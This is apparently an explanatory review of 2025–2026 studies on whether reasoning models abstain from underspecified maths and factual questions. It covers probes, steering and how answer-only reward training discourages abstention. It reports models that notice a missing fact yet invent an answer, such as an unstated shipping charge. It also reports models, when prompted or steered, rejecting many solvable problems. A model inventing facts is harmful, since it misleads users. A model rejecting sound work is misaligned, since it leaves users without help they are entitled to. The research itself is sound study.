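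*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the length of a model's reasoning from its willingness to abstain. The researchers trained four small reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. One reward gave credit for correct answers and correct abstentions, whatever the length. Another gave the same credit but subtracted a small penalty for every token above a minimum.

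| | Before training | Credit only | Credit with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, unanswerable questions | 1,261 | 1,170 | 243 |
| Tokens, answerable questions | 1,055 | 1,068 | 275 |

Both rewards made the models abstain more often. On GSM8K problems with a missing fact, the four models averaged about 71% abstention with credit only and 73% with the length penalty. So cutting the text by four fifths made almost no difference to how often they abstained, at least once training gave credit for abstaining. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 9 percentage points with the penalty and 2 points with credit alone.

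So the lack of a length limit is a plausible cause of the long responses, but it doesn't explain the low abstention rates well. Results from Tong and colleagues suggest that those rates may instead come from training that only rewards right answers to solvable problems. After such training, Qwen3-8B's score on missing-premise problems fell from about 23 out of 100 to 9.

If the rival explanation is right and models write so much because abstaining never earns anything, then credit for abstaining should shorten their responses. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-30B-Thinking did go from 2,839 tokens to 1,200 on questions with too little information, but the reward also included a small length term, which the paper mentions only in its appendix. In the four small models, credit alone shortened responses to unanswerable questions by only 7%. Neither team trained a model with a length penalty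 on solvable problems alone, which would be the most direct test of whether a limit on length is enough.

### Measurements from 2026

The size of the effect in early reasoning models is fairly certain. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), a separate study of problems with flawed premises, found that o3-mini's responses were 3.90 times their normal length and DeepSeek-R1's were 2.71 times. Fan and colleagues found ratios of 3.9 and 2.6 for the same models.

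Newer open models show a much smaller difference. In tests by Gu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from the same generation as DeepSeek-R1, wrote 54% more on questions with too little information than on sound ones. The newer Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote only 7% more. The two sets of questions covered different mixes of subjects, including medicine and history, so both percentages are approximate, but both models were given the same questions.

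The gap in length between answers to unsound and sound questions narrowed because Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote far more than the older model on the sound ones (2,659 tokens against 1,687). It also wrote more on the unsound ones (2,839 against 2,606) and abstained on only slightly more of them (21% compared with 19%), so the improvement is smaller than the narrower gap suggests.

Before the extra training, the four small models in the experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues wrote about 20% more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Their prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning as soon as they noticed. They typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept writing. Adults in the same study spent about as long on both kinds of question.

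The team also compared six reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, with chat versions of the same models. The chat versions' responses showed no clear difference in length between answerable and unanswerable questions. For the reasoning versions, the researchers estimated an 85% probability that unanswerable questions drew longer responses, which is weak evidence for an effect that used to be obvious.

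Longer reasoning can even help a model recognise an unanswerable question. In *TRIAGE* (2026), models had to plan how many tokens to allocate to each question in a pool, ideally giving none to questions without an answer. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B allocated tokens to nearly every question even when the whole pool was unanswerable. But across ten models, the average share of unanswerable questions left out of the plan was 26% without extended reasoning and 47% with it, and eight of the ten improved. These were difficult science questions, and the planning task gave models a reason to look for questions to skip, which a pupil or chatbot given a single problem doesn't have.

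So the extra length has probably shrunk in open models, from two to four times the normal length to roughly 10 to 20% above it, while they have improved much less at abstaining without being prompted to. For the strongest closed models, the closest evidence comes from problems that are too hard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels by how solvable they are. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 84,000 tokens per problem at the easiest level and 74,000 at the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 27,000 to 20,000. GPT 5.4 Pro wrote the most at the second level and the least at the hardest. These models seem to give up a little sooner on problems beyond their ability, but those problems aren't missing any information, so the models might behave differently on problems that are.

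## Models that notice the missing fact and answer anyway

Fan and colleagues checked some reasoning models for early doubts about incomplete problems. The models' responses usually questioned the problem near the start, but usually answered it anyway. Similarly, a few of the younger Grenoble pupils doubted the question about the captain but still calculated an age. A passing doubt in a long text is weak evidence that a model has recognised the flaw. Other teams have looked for better evidence by interrupting models, reading their internal activity, or asking them directly whether a problem is flawed.

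### Three ways a response can end

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 unanswerable problems. The problems were competition questions with the same five kinds of flaw as those in UMWP. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information.

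The team sorted the responses into three outcomes:

- **Abstention.** One problem asked for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗. A model replied that it couldn't calculate this without knowing how ⊗ works.
- **Invented answer.** Another problem asked how much a buyer saves by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement. A model added a $9.99 shipping charge that the text never mentioned, and answered 6. Such a precise figure may be a half-remembered detail of the original competition question.
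- **No conclusion.** The model was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. In one attempt at the ⊗ problem, it kept returning to the sentence about the operation and at one point suggested that information was missing.

The table gives the results for a hand-checked set of 284 problems from the same collection.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
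| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

All five models ran out of tokens more often than they invented an answer. "Err knowingly" is a slightly unfair description of those unfinished responses, since some might have ended in abstention with a higher token limit.

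### Interrupting the reasoning

To test whether the models had detected the flaws, the team interrupted their responses and made them give a final answer immediately. It interrupted the unfinished responses at each "wait" and the responses that ended in an invented answer at each paragraph break. When interrupted, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of the unfinished responses. They could also abstain in some of the responses that had ended in an invented answer, and the larger models could do so more often.

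The team seems to have counted a problem if the model abstained at any of the stopping points in its response. A long response has many of them, so a model that was merely wavering could pass by luck. Because of this risk, the team also asked the models at each stopping point to explain why the problem was unanswerable. A high share of the failed responses yielded a correct explanation.

That request is a leading question because it tells the model that the problem has a flaw, so the model only has to find it. Finding it still takes some understanding, since the team had a reference explanation for each problem and a vague complaint shouldn't have matched it. So the models could often find a flaw once they were told there was one. To show that they had already noticed it, the team would have needed to make the same request about sound problems and count how often the models made up a flaw,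 but it reports no such control.

A later experiment provides some indirect evidence that the models did not often say "I don't know" partway through problems they could solve. The team interrupted the models as before, and whenever a model answered "I don't know", the team added a strict instruction to abstain if anything was missing. This lowered accuracy on sound problems by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. The loss would probably have been larger if the models had often given that answer on solvable problems.

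### What a linear probe reads

The team also looked for signs of the flaw in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Each layer produces a list of thousands of them. A linear probe multiplies every number in the list by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers choose weights that give high probabilities for unanswerable problems and low ones for answerable ones. A linear probe is too simple to solve a mathematics problem, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain information about whether the problem is answerable, in an easily readable form.

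Liu and colleagues trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of problems, each with one answerable and one unanswerable problem, and averaged the probes' probabilities over all tokens up to a given point. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end their accuracy was above 0.8 for most of the models, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

This result has two other possible explanations. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often written that information is missing, and the probe may be detecting those remarks. Or the flawed problems may contain telltale words that the probe can detect whether or not the model understands the problem. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a 2026 study of a related task, reports a similar problem with probes.

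Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, ran controls for both explanations on six newer open models. They probed the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the probe could not be detecting the model's own remarks. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random unanswerable problem higher than a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

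The probes averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 when tested on the kind of question they had trained on, and about 0.5, or chance level, when the training labels were shuffled. The team then trained a classifier that saw only which words a problem contained and how often. It scored 0.24 on the competition problems that Liu and colleagues had used. This is below chance, probably because each flawed problem has an almost identical version without the flaw, and the classifier learned that version's label and wrongly applied it to the flawed problem. Probes trained on these problems also worked on UMWP, and vice versa, with scores of 0.77 to 0.97.

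So before the reasoning starts, the activations already contain information about missing facts that word counts can't explain. The probe could still be detecting something shallower than understanding, such as awkward wording left by editing.

The same controls undermined other probes in the study. On questions nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, the word-counting classifier scored 0.94. In conversations where a user revealed a task one piece at a time, the classifier did about as well as the probe at telling whether the user had said enough. A probe's high score therefore means little until someone has tried the simpler method on the same questions.

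### Stepping in when the probe fires

Liu and colleagues applied their probe to the model's activations at the end of each segment of reasoning. If the estimated probability that the problem was unanswerable passed a threshold, their program inserted an instruction and cut the reasoning short. The instruction warned that the problem might lack information and told the model to stop and write "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on anything missing.

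Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% in the weakest model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and from 54.2% to 78.2% in the strongest, Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems changed little, with effects ranging from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 0.7. The share of problems for which the weakest model both abstained and gave the right reason rose from 14% to 53%, so the models weren't just repeating the phrase.

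It is less clear how much the probe contributed. The weakest model abstained on only 26% of the problems without the inserted instruction, but on 53% when its own "I don't know" at an interruption triggered the instruction, with no probe involved. The team didn't try the obvious comparison of giving the strict instruction with every problem from the start.

Kamiński and colleagues compared a probe with a prompt. They scored four models on a mixture of mathematics and other questions, counting correct answers to answerable questions and abstentions on the rest. Qwen3.5-9B responded correctly 38% of the time without help, 59% when a probe decided when to abstain, and 64% with a one-line prompt about abstaining. The order was the same in the other three models. The test was harder for the probes because the team had trained them on other kinds of question. In the two models the team examined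 more closely, the probes flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems as unanswerable, although half were answerable.

### How many failures follow a recognised gap

No probe is necessary if a model states in its reasoning that a fact is missing. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) searched for such statements in responses to 1,311 incomplete problems. Some problems lacked a premise; a typical one said that a bicycle was travelling and asked for its speed in inches per second. Others lacked a question, such as one that gave the bicycle's speed without asking anything about it.

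When the prompt contained only the problem, five reasoning models asked for the missing premise about a quarter of the time. An explicit invitation to ask raised this to about half. A language model reviewed the failed responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the two models whose reasoning was visible. In 19% to 28% of those responses, the model recognised in its reasoning that it needed to ask. One model wrote, "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer", and drafted a question for the user, but then gave an answer instead.

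Far more of the failures, 74% to 81%, contained steps that dealt with the gap, for example by assuming a value. The two figures differ because a model that writes "suppose the speed is 20" has in some sense noticed that the speed is missing, but treats this as a step in the solution rather than a reason to ask. When the question itself was missing, the models almost always made one up, and they recognised the need to ask in their reasoning in at most 5% of failures. The judge read only the first ten steps of longer responses, so it may have missed later admissions.

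The detection and abstention rates that Gu and colleagues measured give a rough estimate of how often models noticed the missing information and answered anyway. Their judges agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time, both on whether the reasoning detected the missing information and on whether the final answer abstained. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B failed to abstain on 81% of the flawed questions. It had detected the gap in about a third of these failures, compared with about two fifths for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. In most failures by both models, the judge found no sign that the model had noticed the gap. Not all of the questions were mathematical, so these shares could be different for word problems alone.

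### Asking whether something is wrong

Models do far better when asked to look for a flaw. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed science and mathematics questions from about 100 university students and tried three prompts on 1,000 of them. The first just asked the model to answer. The second, a hint, told it to say so if a problem with the question prevented an answer. The third asked directly whether the question had such a problem, yes or no, and why.

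| Model | Just answer | With a hint | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |

The table shows how often each model identified the flaw. In one question, a collection of card decks contains 543 club cards, and Jake takes 561 of them and puts 111 back. When told to answer, GPT-4 calculated that the collection now had 93 club cards. When asked directly, it answered that Jake had more cards than existed. The team compared 646 such pairs of responses and attributed about 35% of the failures to calculating before checking whether the situation was possible. In about another 25%, GPT-4 answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

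Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and fail to use it. But every question in the test was flawed, so a model that always said "yes" could have scored close to 100%. Asking whether there is an issue also suggests that there is one.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a model on general-knowledge questions, some of which contained false assumptions. Without a warning, the model never explicitly challenged those assumptions. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. The instruction mostly made the model object more often, whether or not the question was sound. In one case, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

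False alarms seem to be less common on mathematics problems. When Gu and colleagues prompted their two models to check for missing information before solving, abstention rose from about 20% to 53% and 66%, while the models still answered about 99% of the sound questions. The prompt increased detection only moderately. It mainly made the models more likely to abstain after detecting a gap, which both now did in at least 90% of cases, up from about 40%. This is some of the best evidence that models can detect a flaw and answer anyway, because a prompt that simply made them abstain more often would have led them to reject many sound questions too.

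Warnings still make some models worse at solving valid problems. Yang and Wang repeated their test of impossible mechanics problems on four models from one company, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to explain the flaw. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

### Probes for knowing and for saying

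Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two linear probes to try to separate a model's knowledge from its output. Both probes use the model's activations while it works on a problem. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is actually solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the response treats it as solvable. The researchers used the same problems as in their comparison of languages.

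One unsolvable problem asks how many license plates begin with two different letters, then adds that the two letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 answered 1,170. Its knowledge probe leaned towards "unsolvable", while its verbalization probe leaned strongly towards "solvable".

Across seven models, warning that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the verbalization probe's output. In Gemma 4, the warning flipped only the verbalization probe on 35% of the unsolvable problems and only the knowledge probe on 7%. Even telling the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable led to few false alarms on solvable ones. In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe was better than chance from the first part of the reasoning and hardly improved after that, while the verbalization probe steadily became more accurate.

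The first probe shows only that something in the activations correlates with solvability, so calling it "knowledge" is generous. In Llama 3.1 the correlation was weak, with an AUROC of 0.66. The study also lacks the word-counting comparison that Kamiński and colleagues ran.

The researchers did go further than most by testing whether the probes' directions affect behaviour. They added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering:

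h′ = h + m · α · w

In this formula, h is the original activations, w is the probe's weights scaled to length 1, α is the typical size of the activations, and m sets the steering strength. In Qwen3-4B, strong steering made the model reject roughly 60% to 80% of solvable problems, up from 1%. Steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated a flaw avoided most of these wrong rejections and still made the model abstain more often on unsolvable problems. A larger Qwen model behaved similarly.

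In Gemma and Llama, steering shifted the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models abstained. So far, then, only the Qwen results give some causal support to the idea that models can internally represent a problem as unanswerable and still answer it.

### An invented price

A model may say that a fact is missing only because it has nothing to calculate with. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this with GSM8K problems that gave no basis for the question. In one, Jones has 14 of some item, and the question is "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" A model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42, even though the original problem supports neither premise.

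Madiraju gave four small and medium-sized models 150 problems of each kind. The table shows the results when the added statement was about a person in the problem.

| Model | Flagged, useless fact | Flagged, usable number | Answered, useless fact | Answered, usable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
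| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

"Flagged" means the response said the question was unanswerable. Some responses said this and then answered anyway, so the columns can overlap. All four models flagged fewer problems and answered more when they had an invented number to use, and also when the statement was about a stranger. But three of the four still flagged more than half of the problems with an invented price, so Jones's $42 illustrates a tendency rather than the usual result.

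As Madiraju acknowledges, $42 is also a reasonable answer. Someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" is asking what follows if that is true, and the prompt never told the models to rely only on the original problem, so answering $42 doesn't show that a model accepted something it knew to be false. The experiment does suggest that the response "no price is given" can come from a stalled calculation rather than a habit of checking where facts come from.

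Some other responses can't be excused as conditional answers. In a version of the test based on reading passages, models sometimes claimed that the invented fact was in the passage. Madiraju also altered worked solutions and had Gemma-4-E2B continue them. The model reached the right answer 98% of the time when a late intermediate value was missing, but only 35% of the time when that value was wrong. It could have checked the wrong value against the problem, but it flagged the error in only 34% of all the solutions with a wrong value.

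This model did worse when it was told to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory problems it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on a very small model, and the larger models that Gu and colleagues tested did benefit from checking the question first.

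## What training on final answers does to a model's willingness to abstain

Some models note in their reasoning that a fact is missing and then answer anyway. Training that rewards correct final answers is a plausible cause, because abstaining is never rewarded when every training problem has a reference answer.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model solves a training problem with probability p. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" scores 0. Answering scores p on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining even if the model is right only one time in a hundred.

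Now mix in some unanswerable problems and give 1 point for abstaining on them. The model can't be sure which kind it is facing, so let q be the probability, judging from the text, that the problem is unanswerable. An answer scores only if the problem is solvable and the model solves it, which earns (1 − q)p on average. Abstaining earns q. So abstaining pays when

q > (1 − q)p, or equivalently q > p/(1 + p)

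The threshold is about 0.47 for an easy kind of problem (p = 0.9) and about 0.17 for a hard kind (p = 0.2), so a fairly weak suspicion is enough for the hard kind.

A model with the highest possible score will therefore abstain on many hard problems that have answers. Suppose 20 of 100 hard problems are unanswerable, the model cannot distinguish them from the other 80, and its chance of solving each of those 80 is p = 0.2. Answering all 100 earns 80 × 0.2 = 16 points on average, and abstaining on all of them earns 20. The best policy is to abstain every time, although the model would have solved an average of 16 problems by answering.

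One remedy is to subtract points for abstaining on a solvable problem, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) does. Let q be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, p the probability that the model answers correctly if it is solvable, and c the penalty. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when q/(1 − q) > p + c. With p = 0.2, a penalty of 1 raises the threshold for q from 0.17 to 0.55.

The first part of this argument, that abstaining never helps, is best known from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which applies it mainly to tests. The paper shows that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. It compares language models with students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. Of ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give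 no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers who want high scores on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be. It should answer only if its confidence is above some level t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

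Their result covers questions that have an answer the model may not know, such as a stranger's birthday. It assumes that some response would earn the point. The captain's age problem has no correct number, so a guess should earn no more than abstaining. The exception is a test that has a reference answer anyway, as SVAMP does for its nonsensical problems.

The incentive also applies only to problems in the training set, so a model that never sees an unanswerable problem there gets no reward for answering one. Training on solvable problems can make a model worse at the captain problem only if a habit learned from solvable problems carries over to unanswerable ones.

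### How a habit could carry over

GRPO is a common method of outcome-rewarded training. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average. Suppose a model attempts a solvable problem eight times, answering correctly four times, answering wrongly twice and abstaining twice. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the four correct answers and discourages the two abstentions as strongly as the two wrong answers.

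Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly each problem pushes a model towards one kind of response. For a solvable problem where abstaining scores 0, their formula gives an expected push towards answering proportional to

h(1 − h)p

where h is the model's current probability of answering. The push is strongest when the model abstains about half the time and would usually be right if it answered. It fades as the model stops abstaining, because there are fewer abstentions left to discourage. The same factor h(1 − h) makes it hard to reverse the process, since a model that never abstains can't discover that abstaining has started to pay.

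Bottman and Oblomkov also found that updates on one kind of problem can carry over strongly to another. They trained a small coding model to judge whether Python functions were correct. In one run, they trained it only on functions with bugs. After 30 steps, the share of correct functions it judged correct had fallen from 80% to zero, because it had learned to give the same verdict every time. A model trained only on solvable problems could likewise learn to treat every problem as solvable, although the evidence here is a single run on a different task.

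### Training on solvable problems alone

The most direct evidence comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), in which Shi, Zhao and Song trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only right answers. They tested the models on unanswerable problems before and after training.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models' refusal rates also fell, to 0% or 1%. In the same study, a model trained on solvable problems answered a blackboard puzzle with a condition missing. Someone writes down a set of consecutive positive integers and erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. In the original, the numbers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that condition, the model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered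 37. That answer fits the altered puzzle, because the numbers could run from 27 to 44, but 7 fits too.

Every question came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But the scoring counted a refusal only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", placed in a box. A model that wrote "the total can't be determined" would have failed, so part of the drop could be a change in how the models phrase their replies.

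Tong and colleagues avoided this issue when they trained three models only on solvable problems, because GPT-5 graded the whole response on their scale for missing-premise problems. The table shows the scores before and after this training, with the missing-premise and UMWP scores out of 100. AIME is an American competition for strong school students.

| Model | Missing-premise score | UMWP score | GSM8K accuracy | AIME accuracy |
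|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 → 8.7 | 33.5 → 8.8 | 84% → 94% | 37% → 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 → 5.3 | 43.9 → 10.4 | 88% → 95% | 43% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 → 6.2 | 12.4 → 24.7 | 80% → 84% | 8% → 3% |

Both Qwen3 models became much better at mathematics but much worse at handling problems with a missing fact. The larger model's handling of these problems worsened more, so there is no sign here that greater size prevents the decline.

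The starting scores are suspiciously high, though. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.8 on a test where GPT-5 scored 20 and a Qwen3 model about thirty times as large scored at most 12. This is probably because the team had first trained its Qwen3 models on examples made from its own synthetic data. If those examples included missing-premise problems, the models may have learned to abstain just before the outcome-rewarded training and then lost the habit during it. Their final scores are about normal for models never trained on such problems.

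Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no such preparation, and its scores rose. This is the clearest case of no loss in either study, but it is weak because the model started near zero on the missing-premise test. The training also didn't work very well, since the model's accuracy fell on AIME and on a second competition set.

In the same paper, the training changed what Qwen3-8B did by default but didn't reduce its ability to abstain when invited to say "I don't know". With that invitation in the prompt, it abstained correctly on 73% of UMWP problems before the training and 74% afterwards. On the unanswerable problems made by Shi, Zhao and Song, its score rose from 46% to 52%.

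Shi, Zhao and Song used the same invitation, "if you don't know the answer, reply with I don't know", and found almost no refusals after training. One possible explanation is that they also attached it to the training questions. Their models were trained on it thousands of times, on problems where replying "I don't know" never earned a point, and so could have learned to ignore it. Neither team tested this explanation.

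### Making a tenth of the problems unanswerable

Shi, Zhao and Song also trained the same models with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which a model earned a point only for answering "I don't know". OpenAI's o3-mini made these problems, a dataset called SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), by rewriting solvable competition problems using the same five types of flaw as UMWP. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the rewrites to be properly unanswerable, so about one in eight of the rewritten problems may have rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" when there was an answer.

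The table compares the two kinds of training. AMC is a set of 40 problems from another American competition.

| Model | UMWP refused, solvable only | UMWP refused, 10% unanswerable | GSM8K accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
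| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Each arrow shows the change from training on solvable problems alone to training on the mixture. Three of the four models went from almost never refusing an unanswerable problem to refusing about four in five. Since the runs differed only in their training problems, the added problems must have caused the change.

By the incentive formula, if a tenth of the problems are unanswerable (q = 0.1) and a model can't tell which, abstaining has the higher expected reward only on problems that the model solves less than about 11% of the time. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would therefore have had no reason to refuse easy UMWP problems. These three models must either have learned to recognise many of the flaws, or have already been able to recognise them and learned that pointing them out was rewarded.

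The team also tried making 1%, 30% or 50% of the problems unanswerable. Using 1% had little effect. At 50%, a model that can't tell the problems apart does best by always abstaining, because q/(1 − q) is then 1 and p can't be higher. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable problems, but its average accuracy on solvable ones fell only from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. Both models could evidently distinguish the two kinds of problem fairly well.

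Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. It may have abstained so rarely at the start that the training had almost nothing to reinforce, as the factor h(1 − h) would predict. It was also the smallest model, and may have been worse at detecting flaws in the problems.

After the training on maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B also refused far more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. Its refusal rate on a set of these rose from 1% to 94%. Shi, Zhao and Song take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the set contained no answerable factual questions, so a model that said "I don't know" to factual questions too readily would have got the same score.

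### Does the mixture cause too much abstention?

According to the formula, abstention should spread to solvable problems, especially hard ones. The models lost 3 to 10 points of accuracy on AMC and 0 to 5 on GSM8K, which is consistent with this. But refusals probably don't explain the 10-point AMC loss of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hardly refused even unanswerable problems. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so chance could account for some of the losses, as could the models having fewer solvable problems to learn from.

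Tong and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained models with the same kind of reward and about 30% unanswerable problems. Qwen3-8B scored 6 points lower on GSM8K and 1 point lower on AIME than when trained on solvable problems alone, and Qwen3-14B scored 5 and 2 points lower. The flawed problems that the MIT audit found in GSM8K might be part of the reason, since a model that has learned to abstain on such problems will lose marks on some of them. Neither study reports how many of the lost points came from refusals, which would show whether this explanation is right.

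Bottman and Oblomkov tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so answering should score better on average than abstaining as long as the penalty is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points. Their published ratios imply that the model kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 3, but collapsed to answering at most 3% of the problems in two runs with a penalty of about 9.

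All of these problems had answers. With a penalty of 9, a model should still answer whenever it is more than 90% sure, and a model that averages 70% on GSM8K is probably that sure of many of the easier problems. Yet it abstained on nearly all of them. The formula seems to predict whether training makes a model abstain more or less on average, but a small model may not learn to apply it to each problem. Developers can adjust this by changing the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

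### The stage at which models stop abstaining

Outcome-rewarded training usually comes late in a commercial model's training. The Meta study *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the stage at which abstention falls. Its benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including UMWP and three sets of mathematics and science questions with their context removed.

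The team used Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage starts from Llama 3.1, which has only learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate good responses. The second trains it to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. The third is outcome-rewarded training on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

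The first two stages made the model abstain more often on most types of unanswerable question, but the third made it abstain less. This agrees with the incentive argument, and the team suggests that a clear-cut reward for right answers makes the model worse at handling uncertain ones.

On questions with a missing fact, by contrast, abstention fell sharply in the first stage, before the model had received any reward for final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues think this happened because too few of the example responses were to questions with missing information. A 70-billion-parameter version of the model gave consistent results.

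This is a serious problem for any explanation that blames the outcome reward alone, because missing facts are the kind of flaw that matters most for word problems. But the size of the first drop may be misleading. A model trained only to predict text often continues a question without answering it, and the language model that judged the responses may have counted some of these continuations as abstentions. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but that was on responses from two finished chat models, which are easier to interpret.

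The results also varied greatly between kinds of question. Models recognised nearly all the questions in one set about things nobody knows as unanswerable, but they almost never abstained on a set of medical questions with missing details. The relationship between skill and abstention depended on the questions too. Models that were better at solving problems tended to abstain more on GSM8K problems without their context, while the more accurate models abstained less on questions about recent events.

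The GSM8K problems in this benchmark are also rather crude. The team deleted everything before the question, so all that would be left of James's sprint problem is the question of how many metres he runs in a week. A model can detect missing context like this more easily than a single missing length.

### Comparing reasoning models with chat models

The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench* is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and S1.1-32B, with the chat models they were built from. Both reasoning models abstained less often, including on mathematics.

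These two models were trained to imitate the written reasoning of other models and had no outcome-rewarded training themselves. The experiments on distillation suggest that they may have copied a habit that such training produced in the models they imitated. We can't conclude from these two models that the reward created the habit.

Tsvilodub and colleagues made a broader comparison of six reasoning models with their chat versions, covering models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the chat models were better at abstaining, though that advantage came from four of the six pairs. Half of the test questions were GSM8K problems, either complete or missing a fact.

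The team concludes that reasoning training caused the gap. This is likely in a loose sense, but reasoning training can change the data, response length and format along with the reward. At least one of the six reasoning models had also learned by imitation. The comparison therefore shows that reasoning training as a whole tends to reduce abstention, but not which part is responsible.

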